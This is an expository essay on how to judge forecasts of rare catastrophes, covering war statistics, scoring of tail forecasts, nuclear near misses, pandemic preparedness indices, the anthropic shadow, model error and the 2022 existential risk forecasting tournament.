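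Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter of the list, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939 a large war began every 6.2 years on average, and from 1940 to 2003 every 12.8 years. To simulate a world in which nothing had changed, he kept the years in which wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list. Clauset (2019) reports in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* that 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. If large wars continued at their slower post-war rate, the peace would become statistically significant only after another 100 to 140 years, depending on the model.

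The 62% is high partly because a quiet period anywhere in a simulated history counts. There were 19 large wars up to 1939 and five afterwards. If someone had picked out the years from 1940 in advance, a constant rate would have given them five or fewer of the 24 about 10% of the time. The record favours a halving of the rate in 1940 over no change by about 3 to 1. Even that overstates the evidence, since the date and the size of the change both come from the record. (Starting in 1940 also assigns the Second World War, which began in 1939, to the violent period.)

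Clauset claims only that any change cannot have been dramatic, not that nothing changed. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he added that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might make it possible to detect a change sooner.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data source. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, not just the largest, and estimated the date of any change from the data. They found evidence of a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely in 1950, though the date is uncertain. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* reports an earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort that put the shift in 1965, and Hjort told Apollon, a research magazine, that 1945 was also possible.

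Spagat and his co-authors think the list of wars is biased. Before the First World War, it includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised, so it has none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. This makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. They used another list, Project Mars, with 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that wars began much less often after 1950. The evidence for a decline remained strong when they counted only wars above the median size.

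A decline in the number of wars doesn't show that the risk of a gigantic one has fallen. If Project Mars is the better list of wars, the decline in ordinary wars is fairly well supported, because there are enough of them to count. But a handful of the largest wars account for much of the killing, and there are too few of them to show whether their rate has changed. In *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023), a set of Dupuy Institute slides, Spagat fairly replies to the critics that believing in an unchanged distribution also requires great confidence in an extrapolation. Clauset's test would probably miss even a halving of the rate, so its failure to find a change is not strong evidence that the risk stayed the same.

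### Grading forecasts of extremes

People who care mainly about disasters want a score that concentrates on them. Grading forecasters only on the disasters rewards alarmists, so Lerch and colleagues discuss weighted scores, which grade every case but emphasise what the forecast implied about extreme values. One version sets several high thresholds and adds up a Brier score for each:

score = sum over thresholds of weight × (stated chance of exceeding the threshold − outcome)²

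Suppose the thresholds for a river are 5 and 6 metres, each with a weight of 1. An alarmist says every day that the river has a 50% chance of exceeding 5 metres and a 30% chance of exceeding 6. A calmer forecaster says 5% and 1%. If the river reaches 5.5 metres, the alarmist scores 0.34 and the calmer forecaster 0.90, where lower is better. If the river stays below 5 metres, the alarmist still scores 0.34, but the calmer forecaster scores 0.003. If every flood reaches 5.5 metres, floods must occur on more than about 37% of days for the alarmist to have the better average score.

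Concentrating on extremes discards information about how well a model forecasts ordinary days. Lerch and colleagues cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which suggests that the ordinary logarithmic score gives a more powerful test of whether one forecast is better than another. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also notes that judging forecasts of rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

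Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that there is a more fundamental problem, which is that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an average score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Let S(A, B) be the average score of forecast A when outcomes follow distribution B. Suppose the true distribution G has a thin tail and F has a heavy one. Let M be a mixture that draws from F with a small probability λ and otherwise from G. M has a heavy tail however small λ is, because far enough out nearly all its values come from F.

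A forecaster who states M is therefore completely wrong about the tail. To find the penalty, note that M's average score when outcomes follow M is

S(M, M) = λ × S(M, F) + (1 − λ) × S(M, G)

Under a proper scoring rule the true distribution always has the best expected score. So S(M, M) is no larger than S(G, M), and S(M, F) is no smaller than S(F, F). Substituting these and rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

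The bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the penalty can be made as small as one likes by choosing a small enough λ. If the bracket equals 5 and λ is 1 in 10,000, the penalty is at most about 0.0005 per case. Nearly the same argument applies to the more dangerous mistake of leaving out the heavy tail when outcomes follow M.

The proof applies to every proper scoring rule, including the weighted ones. The truth still has the best expected score under a strictly proper rule, but its advantage may be too small to detect in any realistic number of cases. Asking forecasters for a single measure of tail heaviness doesn't help either. Expected shortfall also can't be properly scored on its own, but a tester can score it together with value at risk. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, tail heaviness can't be properly scored even together with any finite set of other figures.

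Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose a direct, two-part check of calibration in the tail. First, the tester sets a high threshold and compares how often outcomes exceed it with how often the forecasts implied they would. Then, for each outcome above the threshold, the tester finds where it falls in the range the forecast gave for such cases. If the forecasts are right, these positions are spread evenly across the range.

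Suppose 10,000 rainfall forecasts each give a 1% chance of more than 100 mm in a day, and a median for how much rain will fall if that happens. About 100 days should exceed 100 mm, and rain should be above the forecast median on about half of them. If 100 days exceed 100 mm but rain is above the median on 80 of them, the forecasts have the right frequency of extreme rain but badly understate how heavy it is.

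Both checks are necessary. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives the right frequency of extremes on average but is wrong about which days are dangerous, so the outcomes on the worst days are far larger than forecast. They applied the method to European rainfall, which has many forecasts. For wars or reactor accidents, a threshold high enough to be interesting would leave almost no cases to check.

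### Enough events, even if they are rare

Rarity itself is not always the obstacle. In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) simulated models that predict suicide attempts. They used data on about 3 million patients, 0.92% of whom made an attempt within 90 days of a mental health visit. They varied the number of patients from 5,000 to a million and set the event rate at about 0.5%, 0.9% or 1.8%.

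Estimates of AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, became reliable once the data contained about 1,000 events, at all three rates. The reliability of sensitivity, the share of attempts that a model flags, also depended on the number of events. The reliability of specificity, the share of patients without an attempt that the model leaves unflagged, depended on the number of non-events.

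But some measures depend on the event rate however large the sample is. When a standard logistic model flagged the 5% of patients at highest risk, it identified about half of the attempts at each rate, but the share of flagged patients who made an attempt rose from 4.7% at the lowest rate to 9.3% at the middle one and 18.1% at the highest. Overall accuracy is even less useful, since a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 99% of the time.

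If a risk is 1 in 1,000, a million cases should produce about 1,000 events. A large health system can collect a million cases, but nobody can do so for nuclear core melts, so people who study such risks have to find related evidence.

### Pooling similar cases

A single chemical plant would have to run for 254 quiet years before its record favoured the lower risk by 10 to 1, but 100 identical plants would provide that many plant-years in about two and a half calendar years. This works only if the plants fail independently. If they all use the same faulty valve, they may all leak in the same year, and a quiet record from 100 plants is then only slightly better evidence than one from a single plant.

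The plants averaged together also have to be alike. If 90 plants have a yearly risk of 0.1% and ten have a risk of 1%, the average is 0.19%. That may be accurate enough for an insurer that covers them all, but it understates the risk for people living near the ten higher-risk plants by a factor of about five.

A compromise is to combine each plant's own record with the pool's. Suppose the pool's estimated average risk is 0.1% a year, and an analyst counts this as half a leak in 500 plant-years. A plant with one leak in 50 years then gets an estimate of 1.5/550, or 0.27%, instead of the 2% from its own record alone. A plant with no leaks in 50 years gets 0.5/550, or 0.09%. If the plants differ a lot, the pool should count for fewer years. But a short record of rare leaks shows little about how much the plants differ, so the analyst has to rely partly on engineering knowledge.

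### Extrapolating from smaller events

Small wars and small accidents are much more common than large ones. If sizes follow a power law, as in Clauset's curve for wars, a single formula describes the frequency of both small and large events. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* notes that this pattern implies no fundamental statistical difference between rare catastrophic wars and common smaller ones. An analyst could then estimate the curve from the smaller events and use it to calculate how often large ones should occur.

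The result is very sensitive to the exponent, which Clauset estimates at 0.53 with a standard error of 0.07. At 0.53, 2.6% of wars above the 7,000-death threshold would have more than 7 million battle deaths. Changing the exponent by two standard errors either way makes this 1.0% or 6.8%. The range is wider for larger wars, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the curve bends.

The pattern seen in small civil wars apparently does not hold for the largest ones, so extending it would predict too many huge civil wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied how battle deaths change from one year of a conflict to the next. In civil wars, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold, which helps explain how a few wars become enormous. But very large civil wars tend to become less intense, which limits their final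 size, while wars between states have a persistent risk of further escalation.

Knowing how small events grow into large ones helps an analyst decide how far to extend the curve. The evidence about that growth is weak for wars between states, the most dangerous kind. Clauset and colleagues found no significant difference between the yearly changes in civil wars and those in wars between states, but they had only 97 such changes for wars between states, from 18 conflicts.

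### Near misses

Some disasters require several failures in a row, and an event that stops partway is evidence about the earlier steps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used such events since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. When a reactor loses outside power or a safety pump fails, analysts use a risk model to calculate the chance that the event would have led to core damage. They call the event a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Analysts put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

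Adding up these chances and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimate of the core damage rate without waiting for more core melts. The programme's first report, by Joseph Minarick and Christine Kukielka (1982), covered 1969 to 1979 and put the rate between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The nuclear industry disputed this estimate, which was at least 34 times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. American commercial reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. Even at the lower rate, the chance of that is about 0.1%, so either the estimate was too high or the plants became much safer.

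Adding up the probabilities assigned to near misses can exaggerate the risk. Suppose a plant needs cooling 10,000 times, and its main pump and its backup each fail independently one time in 100. On average, both will fail together once. But the main pump will also fail alone about 99 times, and each time an analyst adds 0.01 for the chance that the backup would have failed too, which comes to about 1. The backup's failures alone add about 1 more. With the one real accident, the total is about 3, three times the true figure. Analysts can avoid this by counting at only one stage, for instance by adding 0.01 each time the main pump fails, whether or not the backup works.

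A more serious weakness is that the chance of the last step comes from a model. Suppose the model assumes that the backup fails one time in a hundred when the main pump has failed, but a hidden fault makes it fail one time in ten. The analyst will understate the risk of an accident tenfold, even with a correct count of the main pump's failures. Near misses provide good evidence about the steps that happen often, but much less about the last one.

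Near misses are useful only if they have the same causes as accidents. Sometimes they clearly do. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and the operators found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later almost the same sequence destroyed the core at Three Mile Island.

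Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) tested the idea more systematically on incidents from British railways. They sorted the causes into 21 types and compared each type's share among near misses, incidents that caused damage, and those that caused injury or death. Only three types differed significantly. This supports the use of near misses, but a comparison of this size could miss moderate differences. Rail incidents that injure one person may also be poor evidence about crashes that kill dozens.

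Minor accidents can be a poor guide to catastrophes. BP's refinery at Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. Falls and cuts have little in common with an overfilled tower of flammable liquid, and the official inquiries criticised BP for treating injury rates as a measure of the risk of explosions. In Finnish construction, Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998) found that the rate of fatal accidents tended to be higher when the rate of recorded non-fatal ones was lower. Under-reporting may explain part of this, but anyone who took a low count of minor accidents as a sign of safety would still be misled.

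Someone who wants to predict explosions should therefore count the events that can lead to one, such as overfilled vessels and failed alarms. Researchers could then check whether refineries with more of these events go on to have more fires, which are common enough that researchers could have an answer within a few years.

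## When does a long record of outcomes mislead?

Even a large record of outcomes can mislead if forecasts change what happens, if some outcomes go unrecorded, or if the future differs from the past. A refinery company that logs every overfilled vessel and failed alarm may have thousands of entries within a few years, but under any of these conditions, more data of the same kind only makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

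### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 1,000 patients has a 20% chance of a heart attack if untreated. Their doctors see the forecast and prescribe a drug that halves the risk. About 100 patients have heart attacks instead of 200, so the model seems to have predicted twice the true risk. A record of 100,000 patients would only make a tester more confident in this mistaken conclusion. If the hospital then refits the model to the new data, it will predict a 10% risk for such patients, and doctors may stop prescribing the drug that keeps the risk that low.

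A harmful model can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict survival and reserves the treatment for the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it would have helped.

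Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's score.

| Tumour | Patients | Alive after six months if all are treated | Alive after six months if the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, but the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC rises because the model already ranked patients with fast-growing tumours lower, and withdrawing their treatment widened the gap in outcomes between them and other patients.

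A helpful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 patients have a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 1,000 have a 10% risk, and doctors use the model to give the drug only to the first group. The drug lowers that group's risk to 10%, the same as the second group's, so the model's AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.50, no better than random guessing. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model whose use had prevented 100 heart attacks.

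The change does affect calibration. In the radiotherapy example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% survived. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the doctors either treat patients as before or have changed treatment only where it makes no difference to the outcome. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This goes slightly too far, because a model could help doctors withdraw a treatment that does not prolong life but has unpleasant side effects. If the hospital had stopped radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same and those patients would have been better off.

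The proofs cover a simple case where all patients previously had the same treatment and the model uses one yes-or-no feature. Simulations of that case produced harmful models with a rising AUC even when the treatment effects were not extreme.

One remedy is to forecast the risk under each possible treatment, which statisticians call prediction under intervention. The heart model would then give a 20% risk without the drug and 10% with it, and a tester could check each figure on the patients it applies to. But doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so a model that only compares treated patients with untreated ones may underestimate the drug's benefit. Randomised trials of the drug avoid this problem.

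Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether using a model helps patients. Some doctors or other caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model and the rest do not, and researchers compare how the two groups' patients fare. Comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts the model is weaker evidence, since other policies may change at the same time.

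Forecasters of floods or wars can rarely randomise who hears their warnings, but they can sometimes forecast a quantity that the response does not affect. If a warning leads a town to evacuate, the death toll is a poor test of the forecast, while the height of the river is still a good one.

### Deaths that nobody counted

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and its partners published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and ranked the United States first. Covid-19 began to spread within months, so researchers could test the scores against a later event.

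The index seemed to fail because countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of 0.31 between the index and reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. A rival assessment by the World Health Organization did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests were unfavourable to the index.

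But the countries that score well also count deaths better and have older populations. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that health systems generally attribute a death to Covid-19 only after a positive test, so places with few tests miss many deaths. Some countries also register deaths poorly, and political pressure seems to have distorted the figures in others.

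Suppose two countries have the same population. The well-prepared one is old and the other is young.

| | Well-prepared country | Poorly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share reported | 95% | 20% |
| Reported deaths | 9,500 | 4,000 |
| Deaths expected from its age structure | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The well-prepared country did more than twice as badly by reported deaths, but five times as well after allowing for both problems. Adding more countries with the same faults in their records would only make the false pattern look more certain.

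Researchers can get round poor reporting by using excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected in normal times. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected the necessary data for 103 countries and territories. For other places, researchers have to estimate the excess with a model.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, used modelled estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 for 183 countries. They then allowed for age by calculating

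ratio = excess deaths / sum over age groups of (US Covid-19 death rate × number of people)

The denominator is the number of deaths a country would have had if its people had died at the same rate as Americans of the same age. Before this age correction, the index had a weak positive correlation of 0.11 with excess deaths. Afterwards the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to do better. The relationship remained after adjustment for national income.

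*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how each of the two corrections changes the result. At 300 days after each country's first reported case, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with about 3% more reported deaths. After correction for missing deaths, it was associated with about 7% fewer deaths, and after correction for age as well, about 10% fewer. Only the last association reached even borderline statistical significance.

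This only partly supports the index. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated their analysis with estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths, the relationship disappeared. The result therefore depends on how modellers estimate unrecorded deaths. If they do so partly from national characteristics that also go into the index, some of the correlation may come from those shared inputs.

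The researchers also chose their corrections after simpler comparisons had produced results unfavorable to the index. Their main analysis used its 2021 edition, though they report nearly identical results with the 2019 one. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so people with an interest in the index helped to test it. Age and under-reporting clearly matter, so neither the timing nor the affiliation makes the corrections wrong, but a test would be more convincing if the measure of deaths were chosen in advance.

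Even the favourable result reflects more than preparation for epidemics. The index's "risk environment" category, which covers factors such as political stability and inequality, had by far the strongest correlation with the death ratio, at −0.59. It was also the only category that still predicted fewer deaths with the other two sets of estimates. The United States had the highest overall score, but its death ratio was the 41st lowest of 57 high-income countries. Well-governed countries may have done better whether or not they had detailed epidemic plans.

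The date of the test matters too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, where differences in age and record-keeping should be smaller. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores tended to report more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. One possible reason is that the virus reached some well-prepared countries first. If so, a test done after only a few months would have measured where the virus arrived as well as how countries coped with it.

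### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore makes such disasters look rarer than they are. Suppose a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on about 50 of those. People would also still live on the 500 planets without an eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. People who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would understate it by a factor of 5.5.

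If P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is

(1 − P + P × Q) / Q

The overconfidence that comes from relying on the historical record grows without limit as humanity's chance of surviving a given type of disaster approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical frequencies for events certain to extinguish humanity. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could have lived to observe.

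Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the inference. He points out that the survivors' long survival is also evidence, because it would be unlikely if such eruptions were common.

Suppose people know that they live in one of two worlds. In the dangerous world, the chance of an eruption is 50% in each period, and in the safe world it is 10%. In both worlds, people have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. After ten periods, they are still alive and find traces of one eruption, which happened in the fourth period.

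| Evidence | Chance in the dangerous world | Chance in the safe world | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all ten periods | 0.25% | 39% | 154 to 1 for the safe world |
| One eruption, in the fourth period, given that they survive | 3.9% | 1.0% | 3.9 to 1 for the dangerous world |
| Both together | 0.0098% | 0.39% | 40 to 1 for the safe world |

People can estimate the rate of eruptions in the ordinary way, by counting them. The chance of surviving the one eruption is 10% in both worlds, so it cancels out, and the combined ratio of 40 to 1 is exactly what the same record would give if eruptions were harmless. The argument for an anthropic shadow uses only the middle row. Given that people survived, finding even one eruption suggests that eruptions are common, because survivors should expect to find few. This leaves out the evidence from survival, which favors the safe world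 much more strongly.

Thomas argues that humanity's survival is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A defender of the anthropic shadow can object that survival should not count as evidence, because nobody could have observed the alternative. In reply, Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so she can treat its survival as evidence. A person on Earth who knows the same history has the same evidence about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason why the two should reach different estimates.

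*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, makes a similar point with Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. If he survives the first round and has to play again, he should keep the same gun, because surviving is evidence that he picked the safer one. Always keeping the gun gives him about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while always switching gives him about a one in 1,000 chance.

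A long record can still mislead when someone selects the cases because they survived. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is weak evidence about the diet, since he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it. Likewise, Earth's survival would be uninformative if someone had searched the galaxy for an inhabited planet and reported only on that one.

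Whether our position resembles such a search depends on what people can infer from their own existence, which is disputed. The forum post concedes that the shadow still arises if there are many inhabited planets and people reason as if they were drawn at random from observers at the same stage of their planet's history. But it is hard to say what "the same stage" means for different planets, or why people should compare themselves only with those observers. Thomas's argument therefore seems stronger.

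If he is right, we can use human survival to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction. With about 200,000 years of history, the rule of three puts the limit on a constant yearly risk at about 1 in 67,000. This covers only dangers that have been present at the same level throughout, so it leaves out recent ones such as nuclear war.

For some dangers, scientists can avoid the dispute by using evidence that does not depend on anyone's survival. Astronomers can count asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, and Ćirković and colleagues themselves consider these searches more important than craters for estimating the present danger. Craters on the Moon could also provide evidence, but they are hard to date, and many of the large ones formed during an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

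### A model that is almost right

A model can also fail because its equations are slightly wrong, even if the record is complete and the forecaster knows the starting conditions very precisely. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate this with fish in a pond. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster uses a well-known equation called the logistic map:

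next week's r = 4 × r × (1 − r)

The true law in their example is very slightly different. If L is the figure that the logistic map gives, their more complicated equation simplifies to

next week's r = L − 0.02 × L × (1 − L)

The two never differ by more than 0.005 over a single week. If the pond starts at r = 0.2, they give:

| Week | Forecast | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
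| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

The logistic map is chaotic, and small differences roughly double each week on average. Forecasters usually deal with chaos by running the model from many slightly different starting points and treating the spread of results as a probability forecast. This works if only the starting point is uncertain, but if the equation is wrong, every run has the same flaw. A forecaster who knew the starting figure to within 0.0001 would say that r in week 8 must be between about 0.37 and 0.43, but the true value would be far outside that range.

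Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting points through both equations. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but were almost completely separate after eight. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference in starting conditions has large consequences.

Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, repeated the comparison with 2,047 starting distributions. The forecasts failed about as badly as before in a third of cases, failed less badly in another third, and stayed close to the truth in the rest. They also report simulations in which a bookmaker used the model to set odds. Gamblers who knew only those odds mostly grew rich quickly at the bookmaker's expense.

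The bookmaker would not have discovered the fault from a long record of accurate forecasts one or two weeks ahead, because the fault does serious damage only later. A record of eight-week forecasts would have exposed it, since far too many outcomes would have fallen outside the stated ranges. The problem is therefore worst for forecasts too far ahead for anyone to have tested. Bradley and colleagues cite a British climate project that gave a 50% probability to a fall of 20–30% in London's precipitation by 2080.

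The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin objected in 2016 that the fish example shows little about climate models. Frigg and his co-authors had supported the example with a general mathematical argument that models of this kind often lack structural stability, meaning that a small change to the equations can change the system's overall behaviour. But a lack of structural stability means only that some nearby equation behaves differently, not that most do or that they diverge soon enough to matter. In 2019 Winsberg and two other co-authors argued that the analogy with the butterfly effect fails for this reason. In a chaotic system, almost any small error in the starting point grows quickly, but nobody has shown that almost any small error in a climate model's equations does the same.

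Other critics say that climate forecasts are about long-run averages, which can be accurate even when week-by-week forecasts are not. In the fish example, the forecast and true distributions overlap again after about 16 weeks. Bradley and colleagues reply that similar equations need not have similar long-run averages, and that a changing climate never settles into a fixed long-run pattern. They think the burden of proof is on those who trust the models' probabilities, but admit they have no conclusive argument that climate models fail as the fish model does.

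Neither side should win by assigning the burden of proof to the other. The fish example refutes the assumption that a nearly correct model must give nearly correct probabilities. But the harm from a structural error varies from system to system, and even in the pond it depends on how precise the forecaster claims to be. If she knew the starting figure only to within 0.01, her eight-week forecast would cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, which is vague but would not exclude the true value. Forecasters can therefore reduce the danger by widening their ranges to allow for errors in the model and by comparing models with different structures, though the comparison is less reassuring if all the models share the same mistake.

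### When the process itself changes

Even a model with the right structure will mislead if its coefficients stay fixed while the world changes. Suppose a river had a 1% chance of flooding a town each year until twenty years ago, when builders paved over the land upstream and the chance rose to 2%. On average, a 100-year record will give an estimate of 1.2%, and a 500-year record will give 1.04%. The longer record's estimate is more precise but further from the current risk.

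Using only the last 20 years removes the bias but leaves too little data, since there is a 67% chance that the town had no flood in that time. Banks face a similar trade-off in choosing how many years of market prices to use. A short record may cover only calm markets, while a long one is slow to reflect a sudden change.

Pooling helps here as well. If 100 towns had the same change upstream and flood independently, they should have about 40 floods between them in 20 years, enough to estimate the yearly risk at between roughly 1.4% and 2.6%. A tester who suspected that the risk had doubled would typically need about six years of data from all 100 towns, or nearly 600 years from one town, to favour the doubled rate over the old one by 10 to 1.

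A better model would include the cause of the change. If towns paved different amounts of land at different times, an analyst could estimate how much each extra square kilometre of paving adds to the flood risk, then test the estimate on towns that build later. The old records become useful again because they show what happens when little land is paved. This works only if someone has identified the cause and measured it in places where it varied. If a change affects every town at once for the first time, such as rainfall heavier than any on record, analysts have no such comparison. The forecast then depends on whether the theory of how rain becomes a flood still holds.

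## Does accuracy on near-term questions carry over to unprecedented risks?

When a risk has no past cases to count, people often judge a forecast by the forecaster's track record. Someone who has correctly predicted elections, prices and wars for years seems to have good judgement, and people might hope that it extends to events that have never happened. Similarly, if a theory of a dangerous technology correctly predicts small failures, perhaps its predictions about a large one can be trusted too.

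The more closely skill at near-term forecasting is tied to skill at judging the distant future, the more a good near-term record tells us about the second skill. Suppose half of all forecasters judge the distant future well. If 80% of them do well on one-year questions, compared with 40% of everyone else, a forecaster with a good one-year record has a 67% chance of judging the distant future well. If the figures are 55% and 50%, the chance is only 52%. Nobody yet knows which pair of figures is closer to the truth, because nobody has graded a large set of forecasts made many decades ahead.

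### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to start collecting the necessary data. It ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, who were selected for their past accuracy, mostly on questions about events no more than two years ahead. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The organisers paid participants for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

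The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with median estimates of 3% and 0.38% for the chance that it causes extinction.

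Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. As support, it reports that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. But those participants may sincerely believe that the danger will arrive late and suddenly, so the pattern is weak evidence about their motives.

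The gap between the groups may also reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The wording of the questions could matter too. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events. Experienced forecasters are probably less easily swayed, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between the groups.

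### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall when experts were graded on their own subjects. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

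But the two groups made different mistakes. The first four rows below give the probability that each group assigned to the AI progress that occurred. The last two rows compare each group's median forecasts for 2024 with the outcome.

| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on competition mathematics (MATH) | Higher than expected | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on exams in many subjects (MMLU) | Higher than expected | 7.2% | 25% |
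| AI score on reading long texts (QuALITY) | Higher than expected | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 |

On average, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably happened because AI progressed faster than most people expected. If they count as one event, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1. The superforecasters were closer on the two climate technologies, where progress was slower than either group expected. A general tendency among superforecasters to expect slow change would explain both results, so the record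 is only weak evidence that either group is better at judging new technology.

Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that always predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and weak evidence suggested that these medians beat the no-change rule. That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. It is useless for judging extinction risk because it would predict survival every year, however high the risk.

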